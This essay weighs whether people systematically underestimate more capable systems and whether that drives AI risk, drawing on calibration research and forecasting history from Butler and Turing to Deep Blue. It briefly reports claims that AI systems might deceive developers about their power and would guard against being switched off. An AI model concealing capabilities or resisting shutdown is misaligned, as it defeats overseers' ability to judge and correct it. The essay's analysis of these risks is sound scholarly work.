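# Do people underestimate systems cleverer than themselves, and is that a major source of AI risk?

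## What the argument claims and what would test it

The argument from human hubris is that people tend to underrate systems more capable than themselves, and that this tendency is a large part of what makes advanced artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress professionally and works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave a small example of the error. In January 2026 she published predictions for the year. By March, with ten months left, she was calling her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

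One forecaster's bad start to the year shows little by itself. To get from errors like hers to a claim about danger takes three premises:

1. People systematically underrate systems more capable than themselves.
2. Decisions to build, release and oversee AI rest on those ratings.
3. Rating a system too low costs far more than rating it too high, and the damage may be irreversible.

The conclusion is that underestimation is a major source of risk from AI.

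Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, came close to stating that conclusion. His *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) opens with the claim that the greatest danger from AI is that people decide too soon that they understand it. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, noted that it opens with the same warning. The claim covers more than underestimation, because someone who wrongly thinks they understand AI may also overestimate it. Yudkowsky went on to remark that the field was notorious for making grand promises and not keeping them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the point about his own field in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), where he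 accused well-known researchers of "denial" and of "betting against human ingenuity".

On the other side, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that the field has habitually been overconfident about how soon machines will match people. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that an AI system can do well on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks researchers use to score such systems) without having general intelligence.

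### Present ability, pace and unasked behaviour

"Underrating a system" can mean underestimating what it can do now, how soon it or its successors will do more, or what it will do without being asked. A person can make any one of these mistakes without making the others.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher says he underestimated AI systems' present ability at software work whose results are easy to check. He measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. He had expected horizons on the easily checked work to be about 4 times as long as on METR's standard tasks, and he now puts the ratio at around 20. Someone who had predicted the trend on METR's tasks exactly, and then applied the expected ratio, would still have underestimated horizons on the easily checked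 work by a factor of about five.

In January, Cotra knew that the best system had a measured time horizon of about five hours, but she misjudged how fast that horizon would lengthen.

The clearest case of unasked behaviour is hypothetical. It comes from *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, a passage on psychology that the AI researcher Andrew Critch cut from a 2018 draft and posted some years later. In one of its scenarios, a team builds a "prepotent" system, meaning one that people collectively could not stop from transforming the world after its deployment. The team recognises or suspects how powerful the system is but overrates its alignment, wrongly believing that it will act in ways compatible with human survival. The team's error is about propensity (what the system tends to do unbidden) rather than capability (what it can do when someone sets it to the task and equips it well).

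One of these mistakes can make another more likely. Critch argues that developers who underestimate a system's power have probably misjudged its alignment too, because both errors come from the same faulty understanding. He adds that some systems might deceive their developers about how powerful they are. The Redwood researcher draws a weaker connection, that if current systems are more useful for AI research than he had thought, research will also go faster than he had thought. Still, applying evidence about one kind of judgement to another requires further argument. For example, a survey showing that experts got dates wrong would not show whether engineers misjudge the behaviour of the model they are working with.

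People can also overrate all three, including propensity. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports Mitchell's view that training data can explain the cases Friedman cited, such as chatbots with hidden agendas.

The phrase "more capable than themselves" is also a problem because it suggests that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects that picture. It argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and that excelling at one kind of task doesn't justify assumptions about the rest. An observer could therefore underrate a system at some tasks and overrate it at others. Russell accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this removes the danger. He points out that chimpanzees probably have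 better short-term memory than humans, yet survive only because humans allow it. This is a good reply to the idea that AI can't be a threat if intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. Anyone testing whether people underrate AI still has to name the ability in question each time.

### Calibration and the kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. Of the claims a well-calibrated person holds at 80%, about 80% turn out true. In her January post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed five tasks that AI systems would probably manage by the end of 2026. She put each at about 80%, so she expected to be right about four of them. If all five came true, that would not count much against her calibration, but fifty out of fifty would suggest that she had been too cautious.

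"Hubris", by contrast, is a loose word for several errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had used "overconfidence" for three of them as if they were one:

- Overestimation of oneself is thinking one's own performance better than it is. A student believes he got five questions right out of ten when he got three.
- Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher against others than one does. A student guesses that she came top when half the class beat her.
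- Overprecision is being too sure of one's estimate. Researchers ask people how long the Nile is, say, and have them give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Ranges of this kind contain it less than half the time.

The distinction matters because a finding about one of these errors can't be assumed to hold for another. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores yet believe they did better. Overplacement bears most directly on the premise that people underrate superior systems, since it involves comparing oneself with someone else, though these experiments only compared people with other people. Overestimation bears on oversight, where an engineer may overrate her ability to contain what she has built. Overprecision leads to surprises, which could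 be in either direction.

In his list of biases, Critch emphasizes the illusion of control, people's tendency to expect more success from their own efforts than the odds warrant, and calls it extremely pertinent to systems that would take control away. Moore and Healy, reviewing the same research, note that people overestimate their control mostly when they have little, and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot. So the bias would apply if people really were losing control of a given system, but whether they are is usually in dispute, and the experiments cannot settle that.

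People may underrate a system because they have poor information about it rather than out of pride. Moore and Healy argue that people with poor information about a performance pull their estimate of it towards what they expected beforehand, so they underrate an exceptionally good performer and overrate an exceptionally bad one, even when they reason sensibly. If this is why people underrate AI, better measurement would help much more than lecturing them on humility.

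### Evidence of a systematic bias

To support the premise that people systematically underrate AI, someone would need a fair sample of judgements in which the errors are mostly underestimates. People would have to make the judgements before the outcome is known, and an assessor would have to score all of them, including the unremarkable ones.

A simple test for numerical forecasts is to count how often the outcome exceeds the forecaster's median, the value she thinks it is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. If her forecasts aren't systematically too high or too low, outcomes should exceed the median about half the time. If they exceeded it in 16 of 20 independent cases, chance alone would produce a count that high or higher only about six times in a thousand. But the cases may not be independent. One unexpected advance in how companies train their models can raise scores on a dozen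 benchmarks at once, and twenty misses with a single cause provide little more evidence of bias than one miss.

Cotra's record illustrates the need for a sample of forecasts. In January, she reviewed her forecasts for 2025 and found that she had predicted nearly all the benchmark scores too high and AI companies' revenue too low. Her March post, with "again" in its title, would on its own suggest that she habitually underestimates AI.

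A list of famous mistakes does not meet the standard, because whoever compiles it has chosen the cases by their outcome. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) lists predictions that underestimated progress, such as Wilbur Wright telling his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Mitchell lists predictions that overestimated it, such as Elon Musk's promise in 2019 that a million fully self-driving cars would be on the road within a year. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) has more recent examples like Mitchell's. It opens with forecasts for 2025 by Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of which, in its author's judgement, had come true.

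Yudkowsky is more careful with his list than some who have borrowed the idea. He grants that people were right to call flight decades away when it was. He concludes from the history that a distant technology and an imminent one feel alike to nearly everyone until very late. This describes unwarranted certainty, which is closer to overprecision than to a bias in one direction. The claim has since become stronger. On the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page "When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?" has the heading "Experts keep being surprised by how fast AI progress happens", and in every example under it, progress came faster than expected. Some of the examples involve aggregate forecasts from many people, which are better evidence than an anecdote about the Wrights, but the selection problem remains.

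Stories that blame a disaster on overconfidence have a related weakness. Collins observes in *Overconfidence* that the people who tell them have rarely measured anyone's confidence beforehand. He adds that most drivers' belief that they are better than average is no evidence that overconfidence led an executive into a ruinous merger.

Judgements about present ability need a different check, because the measurements can mislead in either direction. Testers who put little effort into elicitation, or getting a system to do the most it can, will record abilities as missing when the system has them. Mitchell describes the opposite error, in which systems can learn statistical shortcuts to the right answers on a test, and people who see the score credit them with the skill the test is named after. A fair check would compare what people believed about a system with what it did under thorough elicitation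 and on unfamiliar questions. There is hardly any sample for checking judgements about propensity. The news covers incidents but not uneventful deployments, so a count of incidents has the same flaw as a list of famous mistakes unless someone also recorded what the developers had expected.

### Decisions, costs and rival explanations

If people do underestimate systems cleverer than themselves, it would matter only if they acted on their estimates, and for some oversight plans they plainly would. Russell reports that the most common reply he hears from AI researchers is "we can always just switch it off". That plan depends on the machine not having anticipated it. Russell expects a superintelligent machine to take precautions, since it cannot pursue its objective once it is switched off. In other cases the estimate may not affect the decision, as when a company would release its model whatever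 the test results were.

The premise about the harm done by errors also has problems. Critch relies on it when he discusses scope insensitivity, the tendency of intuition to respond too little to differences in size. He says this can push estimates of risk up or down, but that the low estimates are the ones that add to the danger of extinction. If that is right, errors scattered evenly around the truth would also be dangerous, and the case for caution could survive without any systematic bias. It would then be an argument from uncertainty and would no longer depend on hubris.

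Overestimating AI systems can also do harm. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook on the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. He replies that accidents destroy benefits too, noting that in the two decades after 1990 the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl. That answers people who would ignore the risk, but it doesn't show that overestimating AI is harmless. A hospital that hands diagnosis to a system it overestimates will harm patients, and Mitchell's account of AI systems failing unpredictably in unfamiliar situations makes that a serious worry. The claim that underestimating is worse than overestimating is most plausible for decisions about releasing or containing very powerful systems.

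"Major source" is, finally, a comparative claim. Even if underestimation causes some harm, other things may cause more:

- Competition. Developers may know the dangers and cut corners because a rival will otherwise get there first.
- Misuse. Someone may turn a system to harmful ends after its makers have rated it correctly.
- Known dangers that nobody acts on. People may see the threat and still do nothing.

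Cal Newport, a computer scientist, offers a version of the explanation from competition that reverses the argument from hubris. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames reckless experiments by laboratories racing to build a superintelligence that he does not believe in. In his view, they cause harm because they overestimate what they are building.

Yudkowsky retells a well-known experiment on why people fail to act on a visible danger. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted. Yudkowsky thinks the students held back because they feared looking foolish, not because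 they thought a fire unlikely. If so, correcting their estimate of the danger would not have made them act. Cotra's January post suggests how this could happen with AI. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated within the year, and judged society "utterly unprepared" for such outcomes.

One way to compare these explanations is to ask whether the people responsible for a given harm would have decided otherwise had they rated the system correctly. If so, underestimation was a cause, but if they would have gone ahead anyway, other causes explain most of the harm. The causes also overlap. A laboratory in a hurry tests less and so underestimates its model, in which case both the race and the underestimate contributed, and removing either might have prevented the harm. Underestimation is a major source of risk only if correcting it would prevent a large share of the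 expected harm while the race, the would-be misusers and the reluctance to act stayed the same.

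## 1863 to 1997: the first warnings, and predictions that failed in both directions

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made one of the first predictions that machines would overtake people. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius".

Butler thought it might "humble our pride" to consider how machines were developing. He argued that they were advancing far faster than animals and plants, and that people were daily giving them more of the self-regulating power that would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race." He expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly because machines would need humans to feed and mend them. He still called for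 the immediate destruction of every machine, and wrote that anyone who objected that this was impossible only proved that human servitude had already begun.

It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant, since he also considers whether steam engines might court each other. He gave no date beyond "the course of ages", so nobody can score the prediction. He was extrapolating from a rate of progress, and the idea that people's own psychology leads them to misjudge machines came later, from Alan Turing.

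### Turing and Good

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He then answered nine objections to the idea that a machine might do well at this. He called one of them "Heads in the Sand". The objection was that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that there can't be any. Turing thought people rarely said this openly but that it affected most people who thought about the matter, because "we like to believe that Man is in some subtle way superior". He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do.

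Turing had another explanation for low opinions of machines. He suspected that people who say a machine will never learn from experience or do anything new are generalising from the thousands of machines they have seen, each of which was ugly, did one narrow job and was useless for any other. Their inference is reasonable, but those machines are a bad sample. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, agreed. He wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that most scientists of Turing's day had tended to rely on "primitive scientific induction". This fits Moore and Healy's explanation, which is based on poor information rather than pride. If Turing and Good were right, a few good demonstrations should have changed minds.

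Turing also disputed Ada Lovelace's 1843 claim that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything". She wrote that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing granted that Lovelace had no evidence that the engine could do more. But it was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns.

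Some people restated Lovelace's point as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, though he admitted this was largely because he did his calculations carelessly. He traced the objection to a mistaken assumption he thought common among philosophers and mathematicians, that someone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He had put a small program on the computer at Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. He added that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

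That is a good answer to people who think that whoever writes a machine's rules must know what results they will produce. But dice are unpredictable too, so unpredictability doesn't show that the machine is clever.

In a 1951 radio lecture, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting their power at crucial moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Nearly seventy years later, Russell was still hearing people propose switching the machine off. Turing also said in the lecture that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. In another 1951 talk, he said he expected the machines to take control at some stage, and cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

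Good (1966), in a paper usually dated to 1965, made the best-known argument for how machines might overtake people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

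People who quote this passage often drop the condition, as Gizmodo has pointed out. They also tend to leave out Good's opening sentence, in which he says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His condition is strange because it has people asking the machine how to control it, and the machine's advice would be worth having only if it was already docile. Good had been more direct in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

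The danger Good described doesn't require anyone to underestimate the machine, since a designer could foresee the explosion perfectly and still get the machine's aims wrong. Good overestimated the pace of progress. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good came to suspect that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

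### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he came closer than Turing or Good to the full argument from hubris, because he linked a popular misjudgement to a danger.

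The misjudgement was that machines can't be original, or that nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put in. From this, Wiener wrote, people conclude that they can always interfere with a machine they have made, and on that basis they had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques". He blamed their poor understanding of how modern machines work. He then argued against them roughly as follows:

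1. A machine can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent than they are, simply by being faster and more precise.
2. People may need longer to understand how the machine does the task than the machine needs to finish it.
3. To prevent a disaster, people need more than the power to stop the machine. They also need to know in time that something is going wrong.
4. So people may be in control of a machine in theory and have no effective control in practice.

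Wiener compared the operators to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener used checkers (draughts) as evidence that machines can get beyond their makers. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the best total. It learned from earlier games by adjusting the weights to correspond better to winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, though he admitted they were still clumsy in the endgame.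 He concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

He then discussed training a machine for nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real ones, so its makers would have to use war games. If the scoring in those games didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September (extracts are in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or are derived from the programmer's by following his rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical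 as machines.

Samuel and Wiener agreed about the checkers. Samuel had announced in 1959 that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program, and that 8 or 10 hours were enough. He denied that the machine wanted anything of its own, but Wiener's examples don't depend on that. The bottle factory in one of them has no will and does exactly what its owner programmed, yet the owner is still ruined. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are even compatible with Wiener's concern, since a programmer may not know what follows from his own rules until the machine has acted on it. Samuel's reply therefore mostly failed to answer Wiener's point about effective control.

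Programs did later beat their makers, and eventually everyone else, at checkers and chess. Wiener also reported a forecast from friends working on chess, who expected a machine to play at master level in 10 to 25 years. Belle, a chess machine built at Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating in the United States 23 years later, in 1983.

Samuel's own checkers program was weaker than its reputation. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says that its fame rested on a single win in 1962 over a player named Robert Nealey, which people exaggerated as time went on. In 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against two of the world's best players. Yet the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* still credits it with "championship level checkers". According to the University of Alberta, the exaggeration gave researchers the false impression that checkers was a solved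 game, and they largely ignored it for over 25 years. Alberta's program, Chinook, won the world title in 1994, and its makers solved the game in 2007 by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

Wiener had changed his own mind about computers. In 1952, eight years before he warned that the public underrated machines, he wrote a paper in which Samuel (1981) found him complacent. Wiener then believed that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain, and that automatic translation and the conversion of speech into writing were nowhere in sight. Samuel thought that computers had since greatly exceeded these expectations. He also thought that Wiener had overrated computers' prospects in the automatic factory because Wiener, like most people at the time, failed to see how hard it would be to connect a computer to the physical world.

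Samuel never accepted the warning. In 1981 he called Wiener's later writings "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. Two decades without a disaster were some evidence for Samuel's view, but computers then controlled little that could have caused one. The lack of a disaster is also weak evidence about machines that act faster and control more.

Wiener seems to have thought that the public erred in both directions. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he says the danger is "essentially intellectual laziness", and that some people are so bamboozled by the word "machine" that they don't realise what machines can and cannot do.

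### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Calling an opponent proud does not show that he is wrong, and Turing seems to have understood this better than many who came after him. He did not think the heads-in-the-sand argument substantial enough to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and he suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls. The argument needs no refutation because it offers only a wish, but someone who has that wish may also have reasons, which still need an answer.

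Turing's response to the argument from mathematical logic is a good model because it addresses the argument as well as the attitude of people who use it. Gödel's theorem and related results show that for any given computer there are questions it can't answer correctly. Turing noticed that this makes people feel superior, and he thought they made too much of it, given how often they answer questions wrongly themselves. He also gave two replies that don't depend on how people feel: nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and a person who outwits one machine on such a question has not outwitted all machines.

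A speaker's motive does matter when a listener has only his word to go on. If an eminent professor would declare thinking machines impossible whether or not they were, his declaration is no evidence either way, and the listener should keep the view she already had rather than move towards the opposite one. Researchers who promised thinking machines had motives too, since they stood to gain money and fame.

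Pride does not easily explain Samuel's scepticism. He built a machine that could beat him at checkers and told the world about it, but still denied that machines could have purposes beyond those of their programmers. Turing spotted a bias in other people, but that did not make his own judgements reliable. In the same paper he wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming". He also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. No program had convincingly managed this by 2000. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who talked to the language model GPT-4 for five minutes took it for a human 54% of the time, so Turing's forecast was a couple of decades too early.

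### Rutherford, Clarke and the sceptics who were right

Many people who warn about AI cite a short list of famous mistakes more than they cite psychology. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a reaction set off by one neutron releases more neutrons that can set off further reactions. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in December 1942.

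Rutherford had been talking about experiments that fired particles such as protons at atoms. He was right about those experiments, which used far more energy than they released because nearly all the particles missed. His mistake was to conclude that no other method could work. He may not have believed this himself. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford privately took the possibility of useful atomic energy more seriously, and had advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, to keep an eye on it.

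The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected such cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two groups. In a "failure of nerve", an expert has all the facts he needs but can't accept what they imply. One of Clarke's examples is A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Rutherford. In 1926 Bickerton dismissed the idea of shooting a projectile to the moon because the most powerful explosive held only about a tenth of the energy needed to lift its own weight away from the Earth. His arithmetic was right, but only the cargo has to leave the Earth, not the fuel. Clarke put Rutherford in the second group, "failure of imagination", in which the expert doesn't allow for vital facts that are still unknown.

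Only the failures of nerve give the argument from hubris much support, because in those cases people refused to draw a conclusion that followed from facts they already had. In failures of imagination, people didn't allow for facts that hadn't been discovered, and such facts can hinder progress as easily as speed it up.

Such lists leave out the sceptics who were right, and AI has had plenty of those. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated some carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machine translation might be a working reality in important fields within three to five years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on the problem full-time, argued in 1960 that fully automatic translation of high quality was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen".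 A human translator knows that this pen must be an enclosure for a child, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine all the general knowledge of this kind that it would need. An official American committee was similarly pessimistic about the field in 1966, and for decades machine translation stayed about as limited as Bar-Hillel and the committee had expected.

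Clarke's list shows that a distinguished expert can say "impossible" and be wrong, and a handful of cases is enough to show that. But people who cite Rutherford usually want to show that an expert's dismissal counts for little, and for that they would also have to look at the technologies that never arrived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts dismissed 10 of the 20 technologies that arrived and 180 of the 200 that did not. A list of the 10 mistakes would make the experts look unreliable, yet they would have been right in 180 of their 190 dismissals, or about 95%. About 5% of the technologies they dismissed would have arrived, compared with 33% of those they did not. We can't tell from Clarke's list whether the real numbers are similar.

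The list is also unfair because a prediction of "never" can only be proved wrong, while a prediction of "some day" can only be proved right. Bar-Hillel was right about the machines of the next forty years or so. Current language models have no trouble with his sentence, so he now belongs on the list if he is read as having said "never".

Part of the reply still holds. If experts' dismissals fail even one time in twenty, that is too often when the thing dismissed would be a catastrophe, though this is again an argument from uncertainty and not from hubris. The obstacle a sceptic cites also matters. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, whereas no known law rules out a thinking machine, and brains are physical things that think. A flat "never" about machine intelligence therefore deserves less trust than one about perpetual motion. None of this helps with predicting dates,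 which is where AI researchers went wrong most visibly.

### Forecasts, bets and chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first programs that solved problems by reasoning, made the most famous dated forecasts in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They gave four developments ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. This took until 1997, if beating the champion in a match counts.
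- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The best early candidate is from 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Computers were already composing music in 1957, but the forecast is too vague to score with confidence.
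- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like. Some did by 1968, but most did not.

None of the four had clearly come true on time. The two that are easiest to check came true nearly thirty years late.

In 1965, before the ten years were up, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in a paper for the RAND Corporation that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program. He compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He argued that early successes in chess, translation and problem solving had stalled for a common reason. People find a good chess move by seeing what matters in a position, with the rest of the board at the fringe of their attention, rather than by checking a long list of possibilities, and Dreyfus thought that digital computers had no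 equivalent.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which delighted AI researchers. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden the field's difficulties. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that no computer would beat him. The game showed that programs had improved quickly in two years and that Dreyfus was a weak player. It had no bearing on Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would be world champion by 1968, which Dreyfus was right to doubt. But he did underrate computers in supposing that they would have to play like people to play very well.

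While Dreyfus was accusing researchers of overrating their programs, Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, was watching ordinary users overrate his. His program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, broke the sentence up according to a template, and returned the pieces as a question or comment with the pronouns changed. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA could answer "Your boyfriend made you come here". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

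Weizenbaum recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists proposed that programs like it could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was shocked that such brief contact with such a simple program could mislead normal people. These are anecdotes, but in a 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen that included ELIZA for comparison, people took it for a human 22% of the time.

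ELIZA talked like a person, and users read understanding into its replies. Chess programs of the time did not look human at all, and strong players found them easy to despise. This suggests that people judge a machine partly by its manner, so the same person might overrate a fluent machine and underrate a clumsy-looking one.

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie, two leading AI researchers, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Seymour Papert and others joined the bet later, and the stakes grew to £1,250. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, the best program of the day, by 3½ to 1½, losing one game, so he had predicted the progress of chess programs better than some of the most eminent people in AI.

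Levy then went further than his evidence. During the 1970s he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, that he was tempted to speculate that no program would reach the title of International Master before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The first prediction barely held up, as a program called Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989. The other two failed. He had based all three on the observation that chess programming had made little conceptual progress in twenty years. He was right about that, but faster hardware and deeper search turned out to be enough without new concepts.

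Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985, was even more confident. Asked at a press conference in 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "No way" and offered advice to any grandmaster who was having difficulties with computers. Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Kasparov himself beat Deep Thought easily in 1989, and in February 1996 he beat its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, 4–2 after losing the first game. He lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

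In that 1997 match, Kasparov also overrated Deep Blue, though he had underrated chess computers in 1988. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue made a baffling move. A bug had made the program choose at random, according to Nate Silver's account in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), which draws on an interview with Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers. Kasparov and his team looked for a reason behind the move and decided that Deep Blue must have seen a very long way ahead. In the second game Kasparov resigned in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn, apparently because he trusted the machine not to let him escape. It is hard to know how much the strange move influenced that decision. A draw there, with every other result the same, would have made the match 3–3.

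Other people overestimated how much intelligence a chess champion would need. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored with the game. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but could do nothing except play chess. Its success did not carry over to Go, where no program beat a top professional in an even match until 2016. Hofstadter underestimated how well a narrow machine could play chess because he thought the game required general intelligence. An observer who shared his view could have wrongly taken Deep Blue's win as proof that thinking machines had arrived.

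### What Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found

Anyone could pick from these stories to support either side. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford and Kaj Sotala of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead used a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose date had already passed showed the same pattern. If one person predicted human-level AI in about twenty years in 1960, and another did the same in 2000, at least one of them was probably not basing the date on evidence.

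Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, wrote that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake, and that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People still cite the result, though they shouldn't. The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on telling experts from non-experts.

All of these predictions with dates that had passed by 2012 were too early, but that doesn't show that people overrate AI. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of its date can turn out too early but can't yet turn out too late, so even a perfectly balanced set of forecasters would have looked like optimists in 2012. The collection also isn't a random sample, since it contains what people chose to publish and what the compilers managed to find. The narrower forecasts about chess are better evidence of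 direction because their outcome is known, and they missed on both sides. Simon and Newell's forecast was thirty years too early, and Kasparov's was more than a decade too late.

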